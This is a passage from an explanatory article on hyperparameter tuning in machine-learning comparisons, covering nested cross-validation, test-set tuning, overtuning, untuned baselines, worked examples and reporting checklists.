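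Noise can also lead the search to the wrong configuration. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that low variance is at least as important as low bias in a score used for selection. A search still selects the best configuration if every score is two points too high, but it may not if the scores are unbiased and very noisy.

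### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes most of the selection bias by putting the whole search inside the loop. With five outer folds, three inner folds and 20 configurations, it works like this:

1. Hold out one of the five outer folds.
2. On the remaining data, run three-fold cross-validation for each of the 20 configurations, which takes 60 training runs.
3. Train the winning configuration once more on all of the remaining data.
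4. Score that model on the outer fold, which played no part in choosing it.
5. Repeat for the other four outer folds and average the five scores.

Each outer fold takes 61 training runs, so the total is 5 × (3 × 20 + 1) = 305. Varma and Simon found that the result was very close to the error on independent data, both for their random datasets and for others with a real difference between the classes. (Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for something else, a scheme for getting the width of the error bars right.)

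The five outer folds may select five different configurations, so the average score measures the whole procedure, including the search, rather than any one set of hyperparameters. This fits the view of Dahl and colleagues that the tuning protocol is part of the method. It also means that cross-validation does not correct a bad search space. If the range leaves out the learning rates that suit method B, the search will miss them in all five folds, and the final score will accurately estimate the performance of a badly tuned B.

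Deep learning researchers rarely use nested cross-validation, mostly because it requires too much computation. Comparing two methods this way would take 610 training runs. Using a single validation split with 20 trials per method, then running each method's best configuration with five new seeds, takes 50. Nested cross-validation also offers less benefit on large datasets. With 10,000 test images, a measured accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and a single split gives a score free of selection bias if researchers leave the test set untouched until the end.

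Baygin and colleagues accept a single split with a few seeds as a compromise for deep models that take a lot of compute to train. For a comparison, this seems a better use of compute than nested cross-validation, as long as some of the compute saved goes into a wider hyperparameter search for the baseline. Nested cross-validation is most worthwhile when the dataset has a few hundred examples and the models train in seconds.

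### When researchers tune on the test set

Researchers sometimes choose the configuration by its test score, usually because no other labelled data is available. The organisers of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, keep the official test labels secret, so many researchers both tune and report results on the development data. According to Fregonara and colleagues, the developers of the language models BERT and RoBERTa did this.

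Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to compare selection by validation score with selection by test score. They used eight networks for each of five datasets, three of which came from GLUE. For each network they made 30 runs, each with a new split of the data and 30 random configurations. From the 30 models trained in each run, they picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compared the two on the test set.

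The second column below gives the range of average inflation across the eight networks. The last two columns count how many of them overtook another, first when only one network in each comparison was tuned on the test set and then when both were.

| Dataset | Inflation, points | Overtook, one side test-tuned | Overtook, both sides test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 | 0 |
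| RTE | 1.26–2.81 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 0.20–0.85 | 4 | 1 |

Tuning on the test set inflated every network's average score. When both networks in a comparison were tuned this way, the rankings hardly changed. The best network stayed the same on all five datasets, and only two pairs of neighbours swapped places, both of which were already too close to separate. When only one network in a comparison was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 networks overtook a rival they should not have beaten.

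The rankings stayed the same because every network had the same number of trials, so the inflation was similar across networks and largely cancelled out. On RTE, however, one network gained 2.81 points and another 1.26. Their order held because their scores were more than 14 points apart, but that 1.55-point difference could easily reverse the order of two networks with close scores.

The rankings are also averages over 30 runs, and few papers use that many. Within a single run, tuning on the test set reversed the order of 1 to 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs on average, depending on the dataset. Ordinary variation between runs reversed more, from 2.5 to 7.2 pairs.

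The experiment covers random search with 30 trials. A person or program that uses each test score to decide what to try next could overfit more. CIFAR-10 adds little evidence either way, because the networks' scores there were too far apart for tuning to change their ranking.

If an older paper tuned all its methods equally on the test set, its scores are too high, but these results give some reason to think its ranking is right. They don't support the ranking in a paper that tuned none of its methods, because every network in the experiment had 30 trials. If a paper tunes the new method on the test set and runs the baseline at a copied configuration, its comparison is less reliable than the one-sided comparison in the table, where the other side was properly tuned on validation data. The baseline's score is then too low, in addition to the new method's being too high.

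### Overtuning as a reason not to search

Noise can mislead a search, so leaving the settings alone is arguably safer. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) provide the best evidence on this in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They define overtuning as how much worse the final choice performs on test data than the best configuration that led at any point during the search.

Suppose the default has a test error of 20%. The search moves to a configuration with a test error of 16%, then to one that looks better on validation data but has a test error of 18%. The overtuning is two points, half of the four points the search had gained. If the last configuration had a test error of 21%, the search would have ended worse than the default, which Schneider and colleagues call severe overtuning.

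A reanalysis of published search results from seven large collections excluded the 38.5% of searches that never improved the test score by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning, and about 10% showed severe overtuning, meaning that they ended with a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried. Severe overtuning therefore affected at least 6% of all searches, and possibly more, because some of the excluded searches may also have ended below their starting point. The losses may be small in absolute terms, since a search that gains very little can easily lose all of it.

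The risk of overtuning differed greatly between collections. In two of them, more than half of the searches showed some overtuning and over 15% showed severe overtuning. Three collections of neural network results, including the million-run benchmark by Klein and Hutter, showed very little. But in several of the other collections, neural networks were among the methods most prone to overtuning, so using a neural network does not in itself prevent it.

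In a detailed analysis of one collection, Schneider and colleagues found that increasing the data from 500 examples to 5,000 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Scoring each configuration with five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of one held-out set cut the odds by nearly 40%, but took 25 training runs per configuration. Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect levelled off.

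The risk of overtuning is a good reason to distrust a long search on a small validation set, but a weak reason not to search at all. About nine in ten of the searches counted ended with a configuration at least as good as the one they started with. A researcher can also easily reduce the risk by including the default among the trials, then scoring it and the leading configurations again on more data or new splits before choosing. Skipping the search avoids overtuning but leaves the whole shortfall from untuned hyperparameters in place, and that shortfall may differ greatly between the two methods being compared.

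An unsearched configuration has one advantage. If its author ran no other configuration, its score has no selection bias, and a cross-validated average fairly estimates how the method performs at that setting. The average is then good evidence for the claim that one method beats another at those exact settings. A researcher can get an equally unbiased score for a tuned method by searching on validation data and evaluating on the test set only once, at the end.

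## Judging and reporting a comparison whose settings were not searched

A result from an unsearched configuration can support a claim about that configuration, but the claims in abstracts are usually broader. A reader can often use the paper, its appendix and its code to work out how much of the claim the evidence supports, without training any models.

### How to read the comparison

The first step in judging a comparison is to identify what it claims. "A outperforms B" can mean that A wins at the exact settings tested, with each method at its best settings, with a given tuning budget, or with each method's default settings. A test at one shared configuration directly supports only the first of these. It is best to judge the claim as worded in the paper's abstract, because other people will repeat that version.

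The next step is to find out where each value came from and which method it was first chosen for. The appendix may cite an earlier paper, or the code may show that the value is a library default. If there is a citation, the reader can check whether the earlier researchers ran a search, and on what model, dataset and batch size. A shared value usually suits the method it was first chosen for, so its history suggests which method the comparison favors.

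| Somebody chose the shared value for | If the new method wins | If the new method loses |
|---|---|---|
| The new method | Weak evidence, because the baseline may be far below its best | Fairly strong evidence |
| The baseline, on this task | Fairly strong evidence | Weak evidence, because the new method may be far below its best |
| Neither | Could lean either way | Could lean either way |

The middle row applies only if the earlier task matches the current one. For example, several optimizer papers copied the GPT-3 recipe for AdamW, but it was far from the best one for small models.

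The next thing to check is whether anyone tuned the baseline. A sentence such as "we tuned all hyperparameters" may refer only to the new method, so readers need to look for the search ranges and number of trials for each method. Lee, Gitter and colleagues (2021), in *Ten Quick Tips for Deep Learning in Biology*, warn about papers that compare a carefully tuned neural network with conventional models at their default settings. They cite earlier work that calls this the "Continental Breakfast Included" effect and found the bias especially large for methods whose performance varies a lot with modest changes to their hyperparameters.

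If the paper gives ranges, readers can check whether any chosen value is at the edge of one. When the new method has won, an edge value matters more for the baseline, because a wider range could only have raised the baseline's best score. Readers can also compare the baseline's score with those in other papers. If another paper reports three points more for the same method with the same model and data, the baseline probably scored at least three points below what it could have.

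Finally, a reader can work out how large a baseline shortfall would erase the gap, and compare it with shortfalls measured for the same kind of method. By the shortfall identity, a two-point shortfall in B is enough to erase a two-point lead if A is already at its best. LoRA was 2.9 points below its best at one ordinary learning rate, and published baselines for small image datasets were 6 to 18 points below a retuned classifier. If nobody has measured the shortfall for this kind of method, there is no good reason to assume that it is small.

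### What one run can show

Apart from noise, a method's best attainable score is at least as high as the score from any single run:

$$A^* \ge A_u$$

One run with unsearched hyperparameters can show that a method reaches a score, but it can't rule out a higher one.

The same reasoning applies to ablations, which remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Suppose researchers tune the full method and then run the reduced version with the same settings. If the score drops by a point, the part they removed may be useful, or the settings may not suit the reduced version. A small learning rate sweep for the reduced version would help distinguish these explanations.

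Repeated failures do provide some evidence that a score is out of reach. Setting $(1-q)^T$, the chance that $T$ random trials all miss, to 5% gives the largest share of the search space that could plausibly still reach the target:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/T}$$

| Random trials, all below the target | Share of the space that could still reach it |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 59 | up to 5% |
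| 200 | up to 1.5% |

One failed run rules out almost nothing. Even 200 failed runs could still have missed a small region of good configurations, and they provide no information about configurations outside the range sampled.

When an evaluation fine-tunes a model once, without searching for good settings, the result is only a lower bound on the highest score the model could reach. If the run scores 41%, the model can reach at least 41%, but the run doesn't show whether it could reach 50%. A score of 55% would have shown that it could, however carelessly the evaluator chose the settings. Skipping the search is therefore harmless if the run reaches the target, but it can be seriously misleading if the evaluator wants to show that a model stays below some limit. The error can be large. In the LoRA experiments, the same one-billion-parameter model scored 9.1% on mathematics at one learning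 rate and 20.5% at another.

An evaluator who needs to argue that a score is out of reach has to search the hyperparameters. A reasonable minimum is to sweep the learning rate and the number of epochs until scores fall on both sides of the best setting. Someone with better data or another fine-tuning method might still score higher, so it helps to leave a margin below the limit. If there was only one run and it scored 41%, the evaluator should report the result as "at least 41%".

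### When leaving settings unsearched is defensible

A search is unnecessary if the claim is only about how methods perform at their default settings. But readers may take the result as a judgment of the methods themselves, when it partly reflects how carefully the developers chose the defaults. A new software release could also change the defaults and reverse the result. The paper should therefore give version numbers and run each method at its own defaults, because running both at one method's defaults would not test the claim.

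Researchers can also skip a full search if the effect is far larger than any shortfall that poor settings could plausibly cause. That shortfall is hard to estimate, since a training run that diverges can lose nearly its whole score. The 36-point lead on dice probabilities in *Frontier Learning* is convincing because the experimenters also ran the baselines at six learning rates. Even when the gap is very large, researchers should run a small sweep of this kind, or at least check the baseline's loss curve.

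In exploratory work, a researcher with twenty ideas and little compute may reasonably try each once to decide which to test properly. But a single trial favours ideas that happen to suit the chosen settings. An idea that needs a learning rate ten times lower will look useless, and the researcher may never find out that it works. The winner's score is also biased upward because it was selected for being the highest, so the idea needs a new test, with a tuned baseline, before it becomes the main result of a paper.

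Some runs, such as the final training of a very large language model, are too expensive to repeat. A comparison made without a search is still weak evidence, even when expense is the reason. Researchers can often search on smaller models first, although the best settings may change with size. If even that is impossible, they can still usefully report the score the method reached and the settings used.

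### A worked case

In an invented example, researchers compare their new fine-tuning method, N, with a baseline, B. They run both at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which they chose while developing N. Over five seeds, N averages 74.5% on the test set and B averages 72.0%. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.5 points for each method, so the 95% interval for the 2.5-point lead runs from about 1.8 to 3.2. The researchers write in their abstract that N outperforms B by 2.5 points.

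A careful reader would already have doubts, because the researchers picked the rate for N and nobody tuned B. A shortfall of 2.5 points in B's score would erase the lead, and LoRA's shortfall in the example above was larger.

The researchers then train each method once at three learning rates and score the runs on validation data.

| Learning rate | N | B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 73.1 | 70.2 |
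| 10⁻⁴ | **75.0** | 72.6 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 74.1 | **74.3** |

N does best at the middle rate, but B does best at 3 × 10⁻⁴, the edge of the range, so they also run B at 10⁻³. It scores 71.0 there, which leaves 3 × 10⁻⁴ as the best rate found for B. They already have test scores for N at its best rate, so they run new tests only for B, which now averages 73.8% over five seeds.

The lead has shrunk to 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 1.4. B had scored 1.8 points lower at the shared rate than it did when tuned, which accounts for most of the original gap. The check took 12 training runs, two more than the original comparison.

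| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Shared rate only | "At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which we chose while developing N and did not tune for B, N scored 2.5 points higher." |
| After the sweep | "With the learning rate tuned separately for each method, N scored 0.7 points higher (95% interval about 0 to 1.4, five seeds). We did not search the other hyperparameters." |

Neither result supports the sentence in the abstract, but the sweep does not show that the methods are equal. It tried rates a factor of three apart, with one validation run at each, so either method could still be somewhat below its best. If the researchers had been unable to run the sweep, the first wording would still have been accurate.

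### What to report

A reader can carry out these checks only if the paper gives the source of every value. A short table is enough, as in this one for the invented paper:

| Hyperparameter | N | B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Best validation accuracy; three rates for N, four for B, from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
| Batch size | 64 | 64 | Largest that fitted in memory; no others tried |
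| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.01 | Library default; no others tried |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 | Copied from the paper that introduced B, which describes no search |

For any hyperparameters they searched, researchers should report the range, the number of trials, and the metric and data they used to choose the winner. The number of trials should include failed and abandoned runs, because these also influenced the final choice. In the invented case, it should also include the trials from N's development, which might well outnumber the seven in the sweep.

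Researchers should report the same details for the baseline as for the new method. If they didn't tune the baseline, or copied its score from another paper, they should say so next to the result and not only in an appendix.

### What the checklists ask for

Several checklists cover some of this information. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) has 32 items for studies that use machine learning to support a scientific claim. NeurIPS requires authors to answer 16 questions, and rejected 2026 submissions without review if they omitted the checklist. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) lists the items on a third checklist, which natural language processing conferences introduced in 2020. The REFORMS column below also draws on the guidelines in the *REFORMS checklist template* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues).

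| Information requested | REFORMS | NeurIPS 2026 | Language conferences, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How authors chose them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranges searched | Yes, with a justification | No | Yes |
| Number of trials | Not explicitly | No | Yes, at three of four conferences |
| Basis for picking the winner | Yes | Not explicitly | Yes |
| How authors tuned the baselines | Yes | No | No |

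Only REFORMS covers baseline tuning, but Kapoor and colleagues designed it for studies in fields such as medicine and social science. They say that research on new machine learning methods, such as a typical NeurIPS paper, is outside its scope, though parts of the checklist could be useful there. The checklist is therefore least likely to be used for papers on new methods, where its question about baselines is most needed.

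NeurIPS says in its checklist guidelines that the paper or its supplement should explain how the authors selected their hyperparameters. Authors who copied every value can truthfully answer "yes" if they disclose it. They can also answer "no" with a good reason, which is generally not grounds for rejection. The first question on the checklist, whether the claims in the abstract accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope, may be more useful to a reviewer. "N outperforms B" would fail that test in the worked case. Under the question about computing resources, NeurIPS also asks authors to disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, including compute for failed experiments. The answer may reveal a search that the paper does not describe.

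### Whether checklists change practice

Checklists probably change what authors report. Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021, and compared them with a manual check of 50 papers from 2018. Authors reported eight of the ten items more often after the checklist was introduced. However, the later figures come from the authors' own answers, which can overstate what their papers report. At NeurIPS 2019, authors said they provided code for 38.8% of submissions, but reviewers found it for only 27.7%. If authors overstated their hyperparameter reporting by the same proportion, a rate of 70% would really be about 50%.

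After the initial rise, the rates hardly changed from one conference to the next. Papers with "yes" for every answer had a lower acceptance rate than the overall trend predicted, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of their authors answered inaccurately.

Kapoor and colleagues describe a larger effect at NeurIPS, where the share of papers with code and data rose from about half in 2018 to over 75% after the 2019 checklist. They give the second figure as the rate for submissions, but it looks more like the rate for final versions, which Magnusson and colleagues put at 74.4%. The checklist was only one part of that year's reproducibility programme, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), so it may not have caused the whole rise. Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a submission.

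All of this evidence concerns reporting, and authors can report their settings more fully without searching any more. For 22% of the language papers submitted, authors answered "not applicable" to every hyperparameter question. Some of these papers involved no training, but other authors commented that they had taken their hyperparameters from previous work, so the checklist recorded nothing about settings chosen without a search. It would be better to ask authors how many values they tried for each hyperparameter, separately for their own method and for each baseline, because those who copied a value would then have to answer "one".
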